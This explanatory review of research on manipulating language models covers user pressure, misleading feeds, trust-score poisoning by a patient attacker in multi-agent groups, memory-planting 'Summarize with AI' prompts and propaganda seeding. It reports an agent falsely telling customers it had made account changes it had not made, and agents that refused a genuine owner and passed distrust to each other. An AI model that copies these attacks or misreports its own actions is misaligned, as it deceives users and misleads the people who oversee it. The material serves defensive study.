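| Ministral 3 3B | 74% | 90% | 0.62 | 74% | 86% | 0.43 |
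| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55% | 79% | 0.68 | 97% | 93% | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 99% | unreliable | 96% | 98% | unreliable |

Across all four kinds of pressure, the GPT-6 models had a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8, while the Ministral models and DeepSeek stayed below 0.9. The GPT-6 models also accepted valid corrections least often, and rejected more than half of them when the user simply disagreed. A test that counted only accepted corrections would have ranked the two most discerning models last.

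Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give way. It also made DeepSeek and all three Ministral models worse at distinguishing users who were right from those who were wrong. DeepSeek followed the invented textbooks slightly more often than the real ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

None of the six models with usable figures had a higher d′ when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. The citations could have helped, since a model that could distinguish a standard anatomy textbook from an invented one would have had a clue about who was right. Making up a reference therefore takes an attacker no effort and works on most of these models.

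Stronger wording made only Ministral 14B reliably more likely to give way, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to do so. When the user kept up the pressure, models were nearly always most likely to give way at the first objection.

These d′ values compare answers to different questions, and the questions a model always gets wrong may differ from the others in ways that affect how easily it changes its answer. The researchers also left out questions on which a model's answers varied, 14% to 33% of those they could score. A model is probably easier to mislead on those questions, and an attacker can choose to target them.

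### An instruction to change only on evidence

Basta and colleagues then tried to improve the models' judgment with an instruction they call evidence-gated revision. It tells the model to treat insistence, claimed expertise and other people's agreement as reasons to recheck its answer, but not to change it. If the user offers an argument or a fact, the model should rework the problem and change its answer only if the argument holds up. If the user gives no reason, the model should ask for one. The researchers compared this instruction with a one-sentence warning not to simply agree with the user.

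The next table shows how often each of the three tested models gave way to a user who claimed expertise. The first figure in each pair is the rate when the user was wrong, and the second is the rate when the user was right.

| Model | No instruction | Short warning | Evidence instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97%, 99% | 79%, 97% | 11%, 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7%, 61% | 4%, 49% | 1%, 32% |
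| Ministral 3 3B | 62%, 88% | 65%, 85% | 78%, 87% |

The evidence instruction made Llama reject most wrong objections, but also most valid corrections. Llama was no better at telling the two apart with this instruction (d′ = 0.93) than with the short warning (d′ = 0.98), so the longer instruction only made it stricter. At these rates, Llama would make more correct decisions with the evidence instruction than with no instruction only if fewer than about 59% of objections were valid.

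GPT-6 Luna also became stricter under every kind of pressure. Its discrimination did not improve, and fell by 0.37 when the user simply disagreed. Ministral 3B gave way more often than before to wrong users who claimed expertise, although this may have been chance.

The clearest improvement came when users cited textbooks to Llama. With the instruction, Llama still gave way to wrong users 70% of the time, down from 96%, while the rate for right users barely changed, from 98% to 97%. Its d′ was 1.25, compared with 0.33 under the short warning. Llama may have treated the textbook as evidence and reworked the problem, as the instruction required, whereas it treated claimed expertise as a reason to keep its own answer.

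### An agent that can check

In their second study, Basta and colleagues had the same seven models act as customer-support agents. A customer asked to change the email address on an account, and company policy allowed this only after the customer entered a valid code. A system note showed the agent whether the customer had done so. The customer then pressed for the change by claiming expertise, citing a source, reporting that others agreed or repeating the request.

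Five of the seven models never made the change without a valid code, in 960 conversations each. They also carried out at least 98% of the requests that included one. Llama was among the five, although in the first study it had given in to users who were wrong at least 96% of the time.

The system note settled the matter, so the agent didn't have to judge whether the customer was believable. The agent's instructions also said the note was authoritative. The result therefore shows that these models can follow a clear rule under pressure when they have a reliable check, which is easier than weighing conflicting evidence. All the conversations came from one kind of scenario. The researchers did not test system notes forged by the customer, which might work better than pressure. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, most models gave a user's report of a tool's answer nearly as much weight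 as the answer itself.

The other two models failed in different ways. Ministral 3B broke the policy mostly for customers who claimed expertise, in 36% of those conversations, even though expertise doesn't give a customer the right to change an account. Ministral 8B rarely broke the policy but refused half the customers who had entered a valid code. In another 20% of those conversations, it told the customer it had made the change when it had not. An evaluation that counted only policy violations would have missed these refusals and false confirmations.

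### True posts that suggest a false conclusion

A claim is harder to check when it is implied rather than stated. Hu and colleagues gave models feeds of true posts arranged to hint at a false or unverified rumour. Each model first wrote its own account of events, then judged whether the feed supported the rumour.

Acceptance ranged from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.5% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Qwen2.5 3B, at 55.4%, was the only other model below 65%. The newest of the fourteen models had the lowest acceptance rate, and most of the others are now old, so current models may do better than these averages suggest.

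Trust in sources doesn't protect the reader here, because true posts earn their source a good record. By the plain count, seven true posts give a new account a score of 0.89. The models saw no source labels, but accurate labels would not have exposed the attack, because the reader makes the false inference itself. Even if the reader later learns that the rumour was false, it will find no source that lied. A defence based on sources would have to judge what they selected and left out, which a record of accuracy doesn't measure.

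Hu and colleagues tested two ways of checking a model's judgement. In the first, five separate runs of a model voted on each rumour, and the majority accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of rumours, depending on the model family. Voting reduces errors only when the typical voter is right more than half the time. If five voters each had an independent 70% chance of accepting a rumour, a majority would accept it 84% of the time. In the second test, another model read the feed along with the five reports and their reasoning, and it accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of rumours. The reviewing model had no more evidence than the five runs did, and their confident explanations may have made the missing step harder to notice.

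The researchers also looked for signs of manipulation in how the models reacted. They measured how far each post moved a model's belief when the model read it alone, then removed the most influential post from the full feed. This reversed the model's acceptance of the rumour in 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% when they removed a random post. But posts that properly establish a conclusion are influential too. When the researchers wrote feeds that did support their conclusions, the posts varied in influence about as much as those in misleading feeds. An alarm based on influence, with a threshold calibrated on short, plain fragments, would have flagged 81% to 100% of the supported feeds and made the model distrust good evidence.

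### Checking for direct support

They had more success checking what each post establishes. A separate model decides whether each post would prove the claim if accurate, merely suggests it, counts against it or is irrelevant. If a feed strongly promotes a claim but no single post would prove it, the system warns the main model that the claim is unverified. The main model can then answer "uncertain" as well as "true" or "false".

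Hu and colleagues tested this on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, using feeds they composed in the same way for both. They tested four fairly small models, whose accuracy in deciding what to accept rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with real names and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when the researchers rewrote the feeds with fictional names.

Part of this gain may come from greater caution. The scoring counted "uncertain" as correct for a rumour and as wrong for a true claim. Since two thirds of the claims were rumours, a model that always answered "uncertain" would have scored 66.4%. With the warnings, the four models scored 68.3% to 76.8% on the feeds with fictional names and lower on the others. The test also added the warning and the new answer option together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

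The check itself can tell true claims from rumours. It found direct support in 38.8% of the feeds about true claims and 6.3% of the feeds about rumours. Treated as a receiver that accepts a claim only when it finds direct support, it has a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about +0.9, which makes it very strict. It misses many true claims partly because it considers each post separately. Two altitude readings taken a minute apart may prove that a plane was descending quickly, although neither does so alone. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the check to conclusions that several posts establish together.

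### Fact-checking as a security measure

Checking whether posts support a conclusion doesn't help when the posts are false. Schlichtkrull proposes that AI agents use automated fact-checking as a security measure against false posts. The agent would first decide which claims are worth checking, since checking everything would be slow and expensive. It would then search for outside evidence, investigate the source, decide what to believe and explain the decision to its user. Fact-checking researchers have already built systems for several of these steps. An agent could also consult databases of earlier fact-checks, because the same false claims often recur.

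To test the idea, Schlichtkrull gave 19 models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 60 misleading documents, such as appeals from fake charities and advertisements for useless products. Each model had to decide whether to include each document in a summary for its user. Some also received a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The table shows how often the models included the documents.

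| Model | No protection | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of all 19 | 88% | 39% | 15% | 5% |

Charity fraud was the hardest to resist. Eighteen of the models passed on all ten fake appeals when they had no protection. Fraudsters can exploit the hours after a disaster, when people are keen to give and a fact-checker may find little reliable information.

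In all 19 models, the warning about the source worked better than the refutation of the claim. This is encouraging for defenders, who could reuse one assessment of a source for many claims. But an attacker might exploit the same sensitivity to discredit an honest site with false criticism. The experiment didn't test this, because all its fact-checks and warnings were accurate.

The test also didn't include honest documents, so a model that rejected every document that came with a criticism would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show whether the protected models judged documents better or only became more suspicious. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B rejected nearly everything after a single refuting sentence, which could reflect good judgment or a tendency to reject anything that is criticized.

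Schlichtkrull wrote the fact-checks and source warnings himself, whereas a deployed agent would have to find or produce its own. The best automated systems he cites gave the correct verdict on only 60% to 65% of real claims, though newer systems may be better. He also warns that attackers could plant false evidence where a fact-checker will look, much as they fill data voids to mislead people searching online.

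A trust-building attack is especially hard for a fact-checker to detect. Schlichtkrull lists fraudsters who earn a reputation before exploiting it among those who are hard to catch by investigating the source. Looking into the review site, like lateral reading, would turn up only its good record. He suggests that agents should also estimate how risky it would be to trust the source. For the review site, that estimate could include the money at stake in the tenth claim.

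### Trust scores in groups of agents

When several AI agents work together, one compromised agent can mislead the rest. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied this with a standard model of how people influence one another's opinions, the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In each round, an agent forms a new opinion as follows:

new opinion = γ × original opinion + (1 − γ) × [α × current opinion + (1 − α) × trust-weighted average of its neighbours' opinions]

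Here γ is the agent's attachment to its original opinion, and α is its resistance to changing its current one. Suppose five honest agents start with the same opinion and have no attachment to it (γ = 0), while a sixth agent, the attacker, never changes its opinion. If the attacker's opinion has a weight of one tenth in each honest agent's new opinion, the gap between the honest agents' opinion and the attacker's shrinks by a tenth each round. After ten rounds, the honest agents have moved 65% of the way to the attacker's opinion, and eventually they adopt it completely.

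If each honest agent instead has a γ of 0.2, the group never moves more than 29% of the way. But stubborn agents also learn slowly from each other, and if they start out disagreeing, some disagreement remains. Here too, general scepticism limits the attacker by making good advice less useful.

Abedini and colleagues found that this model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the opinions that groups of language models reported over ten rounds. In groups of six, an attacker who argued for a wrong answer succeeded most often at the centre of the network, where all messages passed through it. It turned 65% of right answers into wrong ones there, compared with 33% when every agent could talk to every other and 24% when the attacker was at the edge.

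They then tried giving each agent a trust score. The operator of the system, who knew the right answers to some questions, calculated the scores in one of three ways:

- **Warm-up only.** Agents first answered ten test questions, and each agent's score was the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gave a score of 0.64. The scores then stayed fixed.
- **Random checks only.** Every agent started at 0.5, and the operator updated the scores on a random 20% of the main questions.
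- **Warm-up and random checks.** The operator set the scores in the warm-up and went on updating them.

The system attached the scores to the agents' messages and told the agents to decide whom to follow mainly by score. The researchers also tested a patient attacker, which answered the warm-up questions correctly and then began to mislead the other agents. The table shows how often honest agents switched from right answers to wrong ones.

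| Model | No scores | Ordinary attacker, random checks | Ordinary attacker, warm-up | Patient attacker, warm-up | Patient attacker, warm-up and random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

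The warm-up scores protected every group from an attacker who was always wrong. Against the patient attacker, they were much worse than no defence, because the attacker earned a high score and everyone else was advised to follow it. Sarker and colleagues had found that similar advice on using trust scores helped honest negotiators reach agreements, but here it helped the attacker.

The agents also seem to have relied too heavily on the single highest score. They had instructions to add up the scores behind each answer, but many may have just followed the most trusted speaker. The 95% for GPT-OSS is an average over the three network layouts, so the rate must have been at least 85% in each one, including the layout where every agent could hear every other. In that layout, the honest agents' combined scores should usually have outweighed the attacker's.

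Random checks after the warm-up repaired much of the damage, but three of the five groups still did worse against the patient attacker with this combined defence than with no scores. The attacker in this test lied on every question after the warm-up, which gave the checks many chances to catch it. If an attacker lies on only one question, checking a random 20% of answers misses the lie four times out of five. Even after five lies, there is about a one-in-three chance that the checks have caught none of them. Abedini and colleagues discuss an attacker who targets only specific decisions, but they did not test one.

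The checks also score each agent only on whether its first answer, given before the discussion, was correct. An agent that started with the right answer and later argued for a wrong one would keep a good score.

The message filter in *To trust or not to trust* doesn't need check questions with known answers, which many systems lack. It uses simple classifiers to examine how a language model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input) responds to a message, and from this recognises six faults, including factual errors, contradictions and bias. The filter separated faulty messages from sound ones more clearly than GPT-4o's ratings did. It also sets its thresholds by weighting false rejections and false acceptances equally, which many defences fail to do.

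Giving equal weight to missing faulty messages and rejecting sound ones can still lose a lot of information when most messages are sound. Suppose a filter catches 90% of faulty messages and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If 5% of messages are faulty, about two thirds of the messages it rejects will be sound.

### More reasoning, more suspicion or something to check

Little evidence suggests that more reasoning alone helps models tell true claims from false ones. When Hu and colleagues told two small models to reason step by step about one news event, acceptance of rumours rose from 67.8% to 70.9% in one and from 74.9% to 81.7% in the other. *Lying with Truths*, an earlier paper from the same group (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), had concluded that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible. The later paper is more cautious, and results from two small models on one event can't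 establish a general rule. The comparison also left out true claims, so the extra reasoning may have made the models more likely to accept any claim, true or false.

The study by Basta and colleagues allows a better comparison, because GPT-6 Luna Pro is a version of GPT-6 Luna that reasons more. Their d′ values differed by no more than about 0.1 under any kind of pressure. Luna Pro also receives hidden instructions from its developer, so reasoning may not be the only difference. Both did far better than DeepSeek, which ran with its reasoning turned off, but DeepSeek differs from them in many other ways.

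Suspicion mostly changed how many corrections the models accepted. The evidence instruction made GPT-6 Luna and Llama reject good corrections along with bad ones. Only Llama became clearly better at telling the two apart, mainly when users cited textbooks.

Models discriminated best when they could check something that the person applying the pressure did not control. Llama gave way to almost everyone when it had only the user's word, but it made no unauthorised changes when it could see whether the customer had entered a valid code. The check for direct support also distinguished true claims from rumours, though the check was strict. Nobody has yet tested the same models on the same true and false claims with and without a reliable check, but Basta and colleagues recommend a test of this kind.

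How much a check helps depends on who can influence it. An assistant that doubts the story about the rival's heater could look at an official list of product recalls, which the review site's owner can't edit. If the heater is on the list, the claim has support from outside the site. If it isn't, the fault may be invented or too new to be listed, and the assistant should tell its user it couldn't confirm the story.

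## What has been observed in deployed AI systems

Outside the laboratory, researchers have found businesses asking assistants to trust them, and propaganda sites among the sources that chatbots cite.

### Companies that ask assistants to trust them

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a trick involving "Summarize with AI" buttons on business websites. Clicking the button opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains an instruction to summarize the page and another to remember the company, for instance "as a trusted source for citations".

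Over 60 days, the researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found at least 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, where bad advice can do serious harm. The most aggressive prompts inserted whole advertisements into the assistant's memory. Anyone can make such a button with free tools, which their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

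Unlike a false claim, a planted memory sets how much the assistant trusts a source at the start of every later conversation. In the Bovens–Hartmann example, an assistant that trusted the review site at 0.6 assigned the story about the rival's heater a probability of 0.50. If a planted memory had first raised that trust to 0.9, the probability would have been 0.83. Without the planted memory, the site's owner would have needed about four agreeable claims to raise trust that far.

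A planted memory is also harder to correct. Refuting the story about the heater would leave the memory in place, where it could support the next story. An assistant that counts how often a source is right will trust it less after a mistake, but a stored sentence such as "this is the best site for reviews" has no count to update. By the time the assistant recommends something, the user may have forgotten the click that planted the memory, and sees only the recommendation. Microsoft adds that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust its comments, which strangers can write.

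Microsoft counted only attempts. It noted that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but gave no success rate and no count of the people who clicked. The number of attempts is probably too low, since a search of email traffic misses buttons that people click while browsing. Microsoft also demonstrated the method on an invented productivity website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* includes a screenshot of the resulting memory. The entry listed the site as the user's own preferred source, so anyone reading it later would have no reason to suspect that the site had written it.

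Microsoft's Copilot assistant now filters known attack patterns, tries to separate the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete its memories. That separation may be difficult when a link puts a company's instruction where the user would normally type. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Microsoft also gave security teams a way to search for links containing words such as "remember" and "trusted source", though a company could avoid detection by choosing other words.

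### A check that an impostor would pass

An assistant can also refuse a manipulative message for a poor reason. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, then invited twenty researchers to try to make them fail over two weeks. The agents ran in a live laboratory rather than in public use, but they dealt with real people on ordinary services.

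One researcher emailed two of the agents, Doug and Mira, from his own address. He claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him. But they checked by asking Andy on Discord, using one of the supposedly compromised accounts, and treated his reply, "I am still me, your creator", as proof.

An impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer, so the reply gave no evidence of who sent it. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody has stolen the account. If the owner and a thief are equally likely to say "it's me", the chance is still 5% after the reply. If the agent instead asks for something the owner can certainly supply and a thief could supply only one time in ten, a correct response cuts the chance to about 0.5%.

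The two agents also treated their agreement as confirmation, and one of them called it "good redundancy". But both had relied on the same Discord account, so the second opinion added almost no evidence.

When the researcher offered to prove his identity with a photograph or by answering questions, the agents refused. Doug objected that this would let the person under suspicion decide what counted as proof. The objection was sensible, but the refusal left an owner who really had lost his accounts no way to regain the agents' trust, since he too would have had to write from an unfamiliar address. The agents needed a check that they had agreed on with Andy beforehand and that didn't depend on either account.

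Some of Microsoft's advice has a milder version of this weakness. Microsoft suggests that users ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The explanation may expose a planted memory, but it comes from an assistant whose memory may have been manipulated. Users can check more directly by opening the list of saved memories.

In another case, distrust spread from one agent, Doug, to another, Mira. A researcher had asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After they compared notes, Doug warned that the request was an attempt at manipulation, and Mira decided to refuse similar requests from the researcher. The researchers treat this as a sign that agents can protect one another. But the same exchange could have turned Mira against someone honest, because the main new evidence was Doug's interpretation.

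### How often chatbots repeat planted news

The largest known effort to influence chatbots may be the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a report by the news-rating company NewsGuard, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) says NewsGuard believes the network is trying to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly. NewsGuard's March 2025 audit found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

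A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They put 13 questions to four chatbots from computers in Manchester and Bern, repeating each question four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

The choice of questions can't explain the whole difference. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, and even if those five had produced all 21 false answers, their error rate would have been only 13%. Alyukov and colleagues argue that NewsGuard failed to separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that identified it as disinformation. The two audits also differed in other ways, and NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions.

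The 5% figure depends heavily on which questions were asked. Each question accounts for 32 of the 416 answers, or nearly 8%, so replacing one question with another that fooled every chatbot could more than double the rate.

In a 2026 audit, the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian front group under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them.

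NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran, as described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They asked each chatbot a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?") about each story. The chatbots fully debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

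*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the largest of these audits, which used software to write 6,000 questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. Five models gave nearly 90,000 answers.

| Audit | Questions | Answers that repeated or failed to challenge propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
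| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions about Kremlin claims, each asked 32 times | 5% |
| Demos | Claims by one front group | About 17% |
| NPR | 15 false stories, with a neutral and a leading question on each | 7% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Under 10%, and lower still for ordinary questions |

These rates don't form a trend, because the audits used different questions and different definitions of failure. NPR's 7%, for example, leaves out answers that corrected the story only in part. Meta AI told users that the French magazine Le Point had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. Le Point had published no such story, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video impersonating the magazine. Borrowed names like this also influence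 models in laboratory tests.

The rate also depends on who is asking. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that its regular audits imitate curious users, users who ask leading questions, and propagandists who want help. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request has failed a safety test, but it may not have misjudged a source.

A chatbot can lower its rate of false claims by refusing to answer. NewsGuard's regular audit found false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% a year later, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero as chatbots began searching the web for current events. Excluding refusals, about 26% of the chatbots' answers in 2024 contained false claims, so roughly half the increase came from answering more questions. The rest may reflect worse sources,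 or the chatbots may have started answering the hardest questions.

Most of these audits can't show whether a model judges sources well or is just generally reluctant to believe surprising news about Ukraine or Taiwan. The 15 stories in NPR's audit were all false. Greene and Shapiro included ordinary news questions, but they measured how often the answers contained propaganda, not how often the models rejected true claims.

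### Deliberate seeding or a shortage of good sources

NewsGuard attributes the false answers to deliberate seeding, in which propagandists fill the web with material for chatbots to find or learn from. Alyukov and colleagues instead blame a lack of reliable sources on obscure topics, the same data voids that can mislead people searching online. They asked chatbots about famous falsehoods that the press had widely debunked and about details that appeared only on Pravda sites. All 34 answers that cited the Pravda network were responses to narrow questions. If seeding had corrupted the models in general, they argue, the citations should also have appeared on familiar topics.

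Other evidence also points to a shortage of good sources. In a study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and his colleagues, reported by Abu-Fadel, models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to refute, so their articles might not account for the whole gap. Good reporting can also exist but be unavailable to models. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, points out that many quality newspapers charge readers or block AI companies' software, while state media are free to read.

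Scarce coverage of a topic doesn't fully explain why chatbots cite Russian state-attributed sources, however. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found that chatbots cited them twice as often on peace talks, which the press covers heavily, as on Ukrainian refugees. Some of those citations may have been legitimate, since Russia's position is relevant to questions about negotiations.

The two explanations are compatible, because a shortage of good sources makes seeding effective. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets data voids, since it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids anyway. A more careful attacker could create a void, as the review site's owner would by inventing a name for the heater's fault.

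Citing Pravda sites and supporting false claims were also largely separate problems in the 2025 audit. Copilot gave almost all the answers that cited Pravda sites, while Gemini gave 14 of the 21 that supported a false claim. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini may have learned the false claims in training, found them on other sites or made them up. Counting links to unreliable sites is therefore a poor way to estimate how often those sites cause a chatbot to give false answers.

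Some chatbots question where a claim comes from. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. In a separate NewsGuard audit, Copilot answered a question about the petition with a false figure from AmigoNews.net, part of a network of 13 fake news sites.

### Checking the sources an assistant cites

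Companies often respond to such findings by saying that their assistants link to sources. Microsoft encourages users to review those sources, but its own security researchers warn, without giving figures, that people don't always check an assistant's recommendations the way they would check a stranger's advice. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to release aggregated data on how people use chatbots, because most research relies on artificial experiments.

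A user who opens the links can catch some errors. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries, according to NPR. Somebody who looked for the Le Point story on the magazine's website would not have found it. But if an assistant accurately reports a false article, opening the link only confirms that the article exists. Whether the user believes the article then depends on what else they find, as in the trials of online searching.

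Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. He told NPR that the second answer is usually better. This fits the tests by Basta and colleagues, in which a request to double-check made most models drop wrong answers more often than right ones. Asking again won't help much if the second search finds the same planted pages.

### Why a success rate is so hard to observe

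A planted story succeeds only if someone asks a chatbot about it, the chatbot repeats it and the person believes the answer. The audits measure only how often the chatbot repeats it. If a chatbot repeats planted stories in 5% of its answers to questions about them, but only one question in 10,000 concerns such a story, then about one in 200,000 of all its answers repeats one. Google made a similar point when it objected that NPR's questions were "rare". But an attacker can make such questions more common by spreading a rumour on social media, so that curious people ask their chatbots about it.

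Microsoft's count covers an even earlier step, because a link in an email does nothing until somebody clicks it and an assistant saves the instruction. A company with access to its assistant's memories could count how many contain a planted entry. The company would still have to find out which recommendations the entry changed, perhaps by running the same requests without it.

None of the cases here is a trust-building attack. That may be because planting a memory or copying a magazine's name is quicker. But audits have to start with falsehoods already exposed and sites already known to be bad, so they would miss the review site, with its nine true claims and one undiscovered lie.
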